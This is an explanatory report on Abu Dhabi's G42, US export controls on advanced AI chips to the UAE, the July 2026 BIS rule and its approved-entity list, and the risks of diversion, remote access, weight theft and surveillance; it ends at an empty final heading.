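# The debate over G42 and AI computing power in the Gulf

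## G42, the chip agreements and the export rules

G42, a state-backed technology company in Abu Dhabi, is working with American firms to fill data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Critics fear that China will gain access to the chips, that an authoritarian state will misuse them and that the United States will lose oversight of what runs on them. Supporters expect that giving the Gulf conditional access to the chips will draw it away from China and towards American security standards.

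Much of the argument depends on details of ownership and export law, especially who in the UAE may now buy such chips without first asking the US government for permission.

### The company

G42, short for Group 42, was founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, so questions about the company's independence usually involve the Emirati state as well. G42 had close ties to Chinese technology companies in its early years but later said it had cut those ties.

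Several related companies appear repeatedly in the agreements. Core42 sells cloud computing, which lets customers use its machines over a network. Khazna builds and runs data centres. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, a fund dating from 2024 that invests in AI companies and infrastructure. American regulators deal with each company separately, and permission for one does not automatically extend to the others.

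### Why the United States controls AI chips

Advanced AI depends on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply in data centres. Developers need it first to train a model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and then for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training produces a set of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other chips. Because the weights are a file, copying is hard to police. Chips are easier to control because officials can count and inspect them, and they come from a handful of designers, chiefly the American company Nvidia.

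The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it argued that large amounts of compute can be used to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The concern is greatest for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

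An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad. The exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on who may use the item and how. The regulations also apply after the first sale, covering re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. BIS regulates these later movements to catch diversion, the physical transfer of chips to a buyer or country without permission to have them.

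### Decisions from 2023 to 2025

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. On October 17, 2023, BIS extended the restrictions to other countries where it saw security and diversion risks, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. The new chip rule took effect on November 17, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

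The 2023 chip controls covered the UAE because they applied to Country Group D:4, where BIS lists countries of concern for missile technology, a classification unrelated to AI. Group D, the BIS category for destinations of concern, also includes D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, on security terms that both the American and Emirati governments backed. The licence requirement remained, but G42 now had an American partner with a stake in obtaining licences.

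In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the rule also placed a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that on May 13, 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The announcement did not legally repeal the rule, though many accounts say it did, and the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Exports of the chips to the UAE still needed a licence because BIS went back to enforcing the older requirement for D:4 countries.

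Two days after that announcement, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. Its centrepiece, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), is a one-gigawatt AI data centre within a planned five-gigawatt cluster. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Nvidia and other US companies. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The UAE promised to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure and has since reaffirmed that promise, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

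In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave G42 itself its first large approval, allowing the company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalent. That is 7% of the number reported for a single year under the framework. Both figures are limits on sales, not counts of chips delivered.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case permission with a standing list for some buyers. It published the terms in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its support for American operations against Iran and its export control system as reasons for the change. It published no separate assessment of the diversion risk alongside these reasons.

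The rule makes two changes with opposing effects. First, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group with the most generous access to licence exceptions. A licence exception lets exporters ship certain goods without an individual licence if they meet set conditions. The broadest, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for uses such as oil production and civil nuclear power. The move is unusual. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that such trust is normally based on membership of four international export control regimes, and the UAE belongs to none of them.

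By itself, moving the country from D:4 to A:5 would have let nearly every buyer there get AI chips without a licence. BIS was enforcing the chip licence requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

BIS therefore restored the licence requirement in two ways. For the most powerful chips, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced that it would continue to enforce this for the UAE, as well as for the Group D destinations and the companies to which BIS already applied it. For a second, less powerful tier, BIS added the UAE by name to the paragraph that requires a licence. Both requirements have one exemption, for chips whose final recipient and end users are all approved entities, meaning organisations that BIS has listed by name or class in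 a new supplement to the regulations.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA exception for other goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No licence | Eligible | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No licence | Not eligible | April 6, 2027 |
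| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | Not eligible | Not applicable |
| All other buyers | Licence | Not eligible | Not applicable |

The government entry excludes state-owned corporations, as well as contractors and grantees of government agencies, so a company cannot claim the exemption merely because the state owns or pays it. BIS extended the approval of the eight American companies to all their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42, and Khazna is not on the list. G42 and Core42 also received a narrower approval than the American companies. As the law firm Steptoe stresses, they may receive AI chips without a licence but may not use STA for anything else.

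Their approval is temporary. BIS wrote in the explanatory part of the rule that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 (270 days after the rule took effect), they will have to apply to keep their status. As Squire Patton Boggs observes, BIS did not define a US company, which leaves open whether incorporation, headquarters or majority ownership would count. Under the note attached to the list, which does not mention nationality, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a plain reading, becoming US companies would not be enough to keep the approval, because BIS would also have to give notice.

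In the rule's one sentence on MGX, BIS states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the fund for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. Morgan Lewis notes that this statement appears only in the explanatory text and authorises nothing, so each transaction still needs its own review. The statement still drew the sharpest political reaction. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, noted that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

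### Who still needs a licence

Under the rule, two Emirati AI companies have licence-free access to chips for a limited time, and any other Emirati company still needs a licence. Several reports wrongly gave the impression that the UAE as a whole could now buy freely. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, for example, said that the United States had given the country's AI companies "free access" to chips from suppliers such as Nvidia. Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, says more cautiously that the rule makes exports easier.

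Squire Patton Boggs write that an unlisted buyer "gains nothing" from the new country status. This is correct for AI chips and for STA, but slightly too strong for other goods, because some smaller exceptions now depend only on the country. For example, an exporter may now send a drone to an Emirati trade fair for display, which the old listing ruled out.

A company outside the list can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The list could therefore grow quickly, though it could also shrink, because BIS can revise the arrangement without Congress.

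The rest of export law also still applies after approval. The law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) that a licence remains necessary if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or if the exporter knows that the chips will train models for Chinese parties for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An approved entity may therefore still break the law by how it uses chips it was free to receive.

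BIS expects the new exceptions to save only about 50 licence applications a year. That number is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because one approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025. The US government gives up the chance to examine each large shipment before it leaves and to attach conditions to it. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the change will improve security rather than weaken it, and that some of the commentary on the rule has been "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

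### Changes up to December 2026

The approved list was still in force and still named G42 on August 26, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, last checked that day. A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are, that will go into data centres supplying large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. US export controls had not previously barred data centres from selling remote access, the use of chips over a network, to customers who could not have imported the chips themselves, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule closes part of that gap.

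BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. The UAE is not among the five. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and this removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had relied on in July to keep the most powerful chips under licence for unlisted Emirati buyers. In its summary of the November rule, BIS announces no change for the UAE and describes the new country requirements as additions to the current ones, so it probably did not intend to lift the requirement for those buyers. But an exporter can no longer rely on the July explanation alone and has to check the amended paragraph. BIS is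 taking public comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, eleven weeks before the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire.

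## Whether China could gain from chips placed with G42

A chip that reaches G42 lawfully could still benefit China in four ways. Someone could move the hardware to China, a Chinese customer could rent it over a network, a thief could copy the model weights stored on it, or partners and staff could pass on what they learn from running it. Export licensing was designed to control the movement of goods, and it works less well against the last three.

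### Moving the hardware

Diversion can begin with a front company that orders servers, ostensibly for ordinary business use, and then resells them. BIS therefore advises exporters to check a new customer's ownership, the location of its ultimate parent, whether the order fits its line of business, and when it was incorporated. Incorporation after October 2022, when the China restrictions began, is a warning sign.

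Some Chinese companies obtained chips without smuggling by buying them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. One source put the number of servers in the hundreds of thousands. BIS responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, and have needed one since November 2023.

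G42 is a poor candidate for large-scale diversion. It is a well-known buyer that wants further shipments, and its chips sit in large racks at known sites. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, so the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved in November 2025 would fill fewer than 500 racks. An inspector could count those in a day and compare a sample of serial numbers with the exporter's records. Electricity use is a second check, because removing thousands of chips would noticeably reduce a data centre's power draw. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, as it noted in the Federal Register.

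Engineers have also proposed checking a chip's location remotely. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Western China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi. All these methods could detect the loss of a large cluster, though a few chips written off as faulty would be harder to notice. None of them shows who is using a chip that has stayed in place.

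### Renting computing time

With remote access, a customer in another country sends its data and programs to the data centre and receives the results over the network. A customer that used a tenth of a 35,000-chip cluster for thirty days would consume about 2.5 million chip-hours, and an inspector would still find every rack in place.

Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can monitor and limit how much compute each customer uses, because they already measure it for billing. A very large job, such as training a frontier model, should therefore stand out. Heim and Egan recommend adding "know your customer" checks, in which the provider establishes who its customers are before serving them.

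Billing records are less useful for identifying the real user or the purpose of the work. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller or a new subsidiary, or split a job among several accounts and providers. Encryption adds to the difficulty. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that G42 executives said Core42's software encrypts customers' data on Microsoft's cloud so that foreign governments cannot read it. This protects Emirati health records from foreign courts, but it would also hamper an American investigator trying to learn what a customer had computed.

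Anyone with access to the building can count the racks, but tracing rented computing time depends on the provider's own records and its willingness to question a paying customer.

### Copying model weights

An intruder or a dishonest employee could steal a model's weights by copying the file, even if no Chinese customer used the chips. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft unless it monitors for large outgoing transfers or unusual access to the file.

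Model theft is a risk only at sites that hold valuable weights. Limiting a site to inference does not remove the risk, because a data centre that runs an American company's frontier model for customers in the Gulf must hold a copy of that model, even if it was trained entirely in the United States. Encryption and strict limits on outgoing data and on who can access the weights would make theft harder.

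American sites are vulnerable too. CSIS cites an analysis by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights requires much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers now achieve in either country. The relevant question is how much a UAE site adds to this risk. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that protection may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. That is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how much harder it would be.

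### Passing on know-how

Engineers who build and run a large cluster learn how to connect thousands of chips, keep them cool and recover from failures during training. They can take that knowledge to a new employer or share it with a partner. Export rules cover some of these transfers. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) said the rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity but did cover the supply of unpublished manuals, plans or technical assistance. Staff vetting and separate project teams can reduce the risk further. Inspectors cannot detect a conversation by checking an inventory, so detection depends largely on informants, intelligence work and later signs of copied methods.

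Among G42's partners, e&, the state-owned Emirati telecommunications company, deserves the most attention. CSIS reports that e& has owned 40% of Khazna, G42's data-centre builder, since 2021. In February 2024, e& agreed with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, to work on energy-efficient networks, including in data centres. In July 2026, Core42 (2026) announced that it and e& would jointly offer AI computing to customers in the UAE and abroad. None of this shows that e& has passed anything to Huawei, but removing Chinese suppliers from G42 alone does not separate G42's operations from companies that still work with those suppliers.

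### G42's record with Chinese companies

In January 2024 the House of Representatives' select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 and consider export restrictions on it. American security officials had already criticised links between companies in G42's portfolio and Chinese military and intelligence firms, as well as the personal affiliations of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. The department later approved chips for the company.

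By then G42 was presenting itself as having chosen American partners over Chinese ones. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both. A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that it had "willingly" sold its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor the month before. G42 also removed Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its data centres, and valued that equipment at $1.7–2 billion. One representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value, so the figure overstates what G42 gave up. Microsoft officials gave some outside support for the removal, saying their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment and discard it.

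The sale of the shareholdings is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. If the report is right, the same official kept control of the assets, and CSIS reasonably calls the transfer more of a reorganisation than a divestment. Still, owning shares in a Chinese company does not give that company access to G42's servers, so the removal of Huawei equipment matters more for the security of the chips than who owns the shares.

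The CSIS paper also calls it odd that Beijing, which has retaliated against other countries for similar steps, did not complain about the removal, and it suggests that the two governments might have a quiet understanding. Beijing's silence is weak evidence of one, because China could have stayed quiet to protect its trade with the UAE. Emirati officials were open about the limits of the break with China. One told the researchers that decoupling was necessary in the "isolated part of our economy" that deals with sensitive American technology. A government strategist called a complete break "anathema".

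Later press reports cited US intelligence on dealings between G42 and Huawei. Just Security suggests that G42's "reported ties to Huawei" may explain why the State Department hesitated over chip exports, but does not describe those ties. It also mentions warnings from US intelligence agencies, repeated by members of Congress, about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Outsiders cannot check classified assessments. These reports are a good reason to demand more evidence from G42 about its partners, but neither Just Security nor CSIS describes a case in which AI chips from a G42 data centre, or computing time on them, reached China. The record is also short, since only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before July 2026, according to Just Security.

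### Security inside the data centres

The fullest outside account of G42's security comes from a CSIS study, whose authors toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE government paid for some delegates' travel and accommodation but did not fund the study or have any input into its content.

G42 gave the visitors documents listing its safeguards. The company had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for protecting information systems. It applied extra checks to customers, especially those training frontier models. American export licences also required inspections, record-keeping, computer monitoring and the reporting of violations to BIS. The visitors saw nothing that contradicted G42's claims and thought the site was consistent with normal industry practice, but they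 could not fully verify the controls.

They mainly doubted the standard itself. Commercial security is designed largely to protect privacy and stop criminals, whereas a state can spend years on one target, recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery. A count of 100 controls is a poor measure of resistance to such an attacker, because the result depends on how well a company carries out each one. The CSIS paper made the same criticism of commercial data centres in the United States.

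In a November 2025 press release distributed by Medianet (2025), G42 announced that its safeguards, now named the "Regulated Technology Environment," would govern the newly approved chips. G42 describes this as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Official approval is better evidence than a company's promise alone, but it does not show how the system performs in daily use.

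To receive the chips approved in November 2025, G42 had to accept security and reporting requirements. Since July 2026 it has been able to receive new chips without a licence, and so without such conditions. It still has a strong reason to behave well before its approval is due to expire in April 2027. But it also has a reason to relax its compliance, which a G42 executive told the CSIS researchers made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors.

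### A Chinese subsidiary as Core42's customer

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology company wants to use Core42's servers in Abu Dhabi to train a commercial AI model. It would clearly need a licence to buy the servers, because its parent company is Chinese, but it proposes to rent them instead.

A Just Security article argues that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions in export licences that no longer apply. But the rule exempts a shipment only if its final recipient and all its end users are approved entities. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) says an exporter must check "every end user — not just the purchaser". The subsidiary is not on the approved list. If it counts as an end user, chips intended for its use cannot go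 to Core42 without a licence.

The subsidiary probably does not count as an end user. The export regulations published by BIS define an end user as the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. The subsidiary would use the chips but never receive them, while Core42 would do both. The July rule cites this definition only in its passage on the STA exception, but the passage on chips has the same wording and does not indicate a different meaning.

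BIS's past practice supports this reading. In 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. It still did not regard cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) calls this a perceived "cloud loophole", which the House has voted to close.

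The opposite reading, that every customer is an end user, would also be odd, because Core42 could then use its licence-free chips only for the few organisations on the list. Yet ten days after the rule took effect, Core42 and e& were advertising computing power to organisations at home and abroad. BIS is unlikely to have approved a cloud company while ruling out nearly all of its customers.

Some of BIS's language, however, could support a claim to more authority over rentals. Its 2025 policy statement treats a change in the use or user of chips already in a cloud provider's possession as a possible transfer within a country, which can require a licence. BIS did not use this reasoning to claim more authority in the July rule.

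Approval also leaves in place the controls, in part 744 of the regulations, on training models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These apply only when a company knows of the purpose, but knowledge includes awareness that the purpose is highly probable, and BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) rules out deliberate ignorance. Under these controls, Core42 would need a licence to train a targeting model for Chinese military intelligence, but the Singapore subsidiary could train a shopping assistant without one. Many models fall between these cases, because a general-purpose system can both write advertisements and analyse intercepted messages.

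Under the law as it stood in July, the Just Security article was largely right about ordinary commercial rentals. Combs reported that Core42's chief executive called some commentary on the rule inaccurate. That criticism is fair for reports that every Emirati company could now buy chips freely, but it does not answer the point about renting.

The November 2026 rule on large-scale remote access by Chinese companies has since narrowed the gap. Bloomberg linked the restrictions to scrutiny after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If BIS traces companies to their ultimate parent, as it does for hardware, the Singapore subsidiary's rental of a large cluster would create a licence requirement for the cluster's chips. Smaller rentals remain easier, as do rentals by customers that hide their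 Chinese ownership.

### American sales to China

Supporters of the G42 agreements can also point out that Washington now allows some advanced chips to go to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, officials consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case. Previously, the default was to refuse them.

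A Chinese company that can lawfully install H200 chips at home has less reason to seek the same chips in Abu Dhabi, and critics cannot treat every Chinese use of an American chip as a breach of US policy. US rules still restrict sales to China, however. An exporter's total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, measured in processing power. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and each application needs approval.

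The rule also leaves out the chips that matter most in the dispute over G42. Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, exceed the rule's performance limit, so BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses to export them to China. It applies the same presumption when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy chips, even the H200. A subsidiary in Singapore therefore has more reason to rent chips than its parent in China does.

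The conditions for China are stricter in some respects than those for G42. An exporter sending H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The exporter must also verify that the provider will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. An exporter sending Blackwell chips to Core42 does not have to make these declarations unless the November rule or part 744 requires a licence.

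## Who controls AI compute built in the UAE, and how it could be used

Several parties share control over a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati state has authority over the site. The owner of the chips can sell or replace them, while the operator decides who may log in and what they may run. American law restricts some of these parties much more than others. Claims that "the UAE" or "America" will control the chips usually refer to only one of these kinds of control.

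### Location, ownership, operation and law

Because the data centres are on its territory, the UAE can cut their electricity, send in police or order local staff to cooperate, whatever the contracts say. Profiting from a seizure would be harder, because a foreign operator can keep encryption keys abroad, erase model weights over the network and withhold software updates and spare parts. The state would have working hardware but perhaps not the models, and it could expect no more deliveries.

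The operator has the most control over daily use because it creates the accounts, keeps the logs and can suspend a customer. US export rules apply to the chips regardless of who owns them. Other US laws depend on the company involved. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, a US court can order Microsoft to hand over records it holds abroad. Against a purely Emirati company, US officials rely mainly on export penalties and the threat to stop future chip supplies.

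| | Microsoft-operated hall | Stargate UAE | Hall run by G42 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Owner of the chips | Microsoft | Unclear; probably G42 for some | G42 |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | G42 or Core42 |
| Reach of US law | The company and the chips | The American operators and the chips | Mainly the chips |

Of these, a Microsoft data hall comes closest to American control. Under the 2024 agreement, Microsoft managed the chips and G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on them, according to a New York Times report summarised by Awesome Capital (2025).

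Control of Stargate UAE is split among several companies. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, and lists Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank among the other partners. The companies' original announcement named OpenAI and Oracle as operators but did not make clear who would own the chips. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 wanted to own chips as well as house them. The Commerce Department then approved sales to G42 itself, and the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would be used for Stargate's first 200 megawatts. G42 therefore probably owns some of the hardware that OpenAI will use. Ownership would entitle G42 to rent, and to the machines when the contract ends, but would not give it access to OpenAI's models.

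In a data hall of its own, G42 would fill every role, and outsiders would depend heavily on whatever monitoring it accepted. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users to show American officials whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg said the arrangement was voluntary.

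By April the State Department was more guarded, saying that G42 and its partners "are exploring" such a system, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The headline of TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

### If G42 became a US company

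G42 and Core42 are supposed to become "U.S. companies" by April 2027, which Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes to mean companies with US headquarters. According to Just Security, Emirati officials reportedly went further and promised that American investors would own most of G42.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of that report, the options included an American majority shareholder or a new company set up in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 would not comment on confidential discussions.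 Two days before that report, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. An analyst quoted in AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* thought the company's plans were still at an early stage.

A sale would leave the chips in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law, and quite possibly with the same people running them. Moving the headquarters would bring more of the company's executives and records within reach of American courts. A majority shareholder could replace the directors, unless the Emirati side kept special voting shares or a veto. A shareholder's nationality can also be misleading, since an American fund may be investing Emirati money. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, and Sheikh Tahnoun still chairs the company. Anyone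 judging a deal would need to know who appoints the board, who can dismiss the chief executive and who holds the access logs.

TNW argues that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right that never needs renewing. This overstates the effect, because BIS could still amend its list and the controls on dangerous end uses would still apply. But taking chips away from an American-owned company would be harder politically.

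### How large the campus would be

According to Just Security, 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or about 350 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, the planned five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, and the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE would hold about 350,000. These are estimates of what the power could support, and nobody has announced orders on that scale.

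A Saudi plan helps check estimates of how many chips the Abu Dhabi campus could hold. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, intends to install about 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts. At that ratio, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 1.6 million chips. The figure of 2.5 million in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) would leave only two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, which is possible but tight.

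The word "chip" is ambiguous because Nvidia's GB300 module combines one general-purpose processor with two graphics processors (GPUs), which perform most of the AI computation. The estimate of 1.75 million chips must refer to GPUs. A rack of 72 GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts before cooling, so 1.75 million modules, with 3.5 million GPUs, would need more than six gigawatts.

It is less clear whether the Commerce Department was counting GPUs or modules, which hold two GPUs each, when it approved 35,000 in November 2025. Filling Xiao's 200 megawatts would take about 70,000 GPUs, which matches the approval if the department meant modules but is twice the approved number if it meant GPUs. In that case, chips belonging to other companies could explain the difference.

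Most of the campus is still a plan. The UAE government expects the first 500 megawatts, a tenth of the total, to come online in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

### Bargaining power over AI policy

According to Just Security, the July rule is likely to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. If an American developer trained its best models in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could delay the company's work by holding up power, permits or visas. Washington would then have a reason to keep Abu Dhabi content when deciding on chips or arms sales. The UAE might never need to make a threat, because companies with billions of dollars invested there would lobby on its behalf.

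Supporters reply that most of the capacity is meant for American companies and for inference. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement reserved a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42 also presented the campus as a base for providing fast services to nearly half the world's population, which would be inference. An operator can move inference elsewhere by copying the model and redirecting customers, if it has spare chips. OpenAI and its partners have promised ten gigawatts in the United States, compared with one in the UAE, so the Abu Dhabi site would be useful to OpenAI but replaceable.

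However, the July rule does not contain that division of chips, and it sets no limit on G42's purchases. In September 2025 Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing tenancies, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Operators can also switch the same chips from inference to training. And American tenants would have something to lose in a dispute with the UAE. The reply is therefore a stronger answer to the fear that G42 will train a rival frontier model than to the fear of Emirati influence.

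Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, argues that sales to the UAE worsen a chip shortage, slow American AI development and create the first real competitor to American cloud companies, Il Foglio reports. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the rule would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, but it gave American buyers no priority. McGuire's argument is strongest for chips that G42 keeps for itself, because when OpenAI rents a chip in Abu Dhabi, the American industry still gets the computing power.

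### Surveillance

The UAE has a documented record of digital surveillance. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had helped the country hack dissidents, journalists and foreign governments while working for DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Three former operatives agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges over hacking for an Emirati company. G42's known connection to DarkMatter is through its chief executive, Xiao, who previously ran the subsidiary Pegasus, which is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.

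G42 has a more direct link to ToTok, a messaging app. The Associated Press identified G42 as the app's sole registered shareholder. American officials told the New York Times in 2019 that the Emirati government used ToTok to follow users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, and its makers denied it was a spying tool.

Neither case involved advanced AI chips, and surveillance needs far fewer of them than training frontier models does. If one chip can transcribe speech a hundred times faster than people talk, a thousand chips could transcribe 2.4 million hours of calls a day, or about 13 minutes for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. A thousand chips is less than 3% of the number approved in November 2025. The UAE could probably do this transcription with older hardware, so the new chips would add more to surveillance by running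 models that interpret the transcripts and pick out people to watch.

Microsoft's agreement with G42 reportedly bans surveillance uses, and TNW says it gave Microsoft audit rights, which journalists and rights groups don't have. An operator can cut off a customer for abuse, but even Microsoft may not see enough to detect it without outside reporting. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

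G42's own data halls have weaker protection against misuse. The common operating picture, if G42 builds it, is meant to detect improper users, but Emirati government agencies are approved to receive the chips. The system might correctly identify a security agency as the user without revealing that the agency was analysing dissidents' calls. BIS can consider human rights when it reviews a licence application, but these agencies no longer have to apply for one.

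### The dispute among American AI companies

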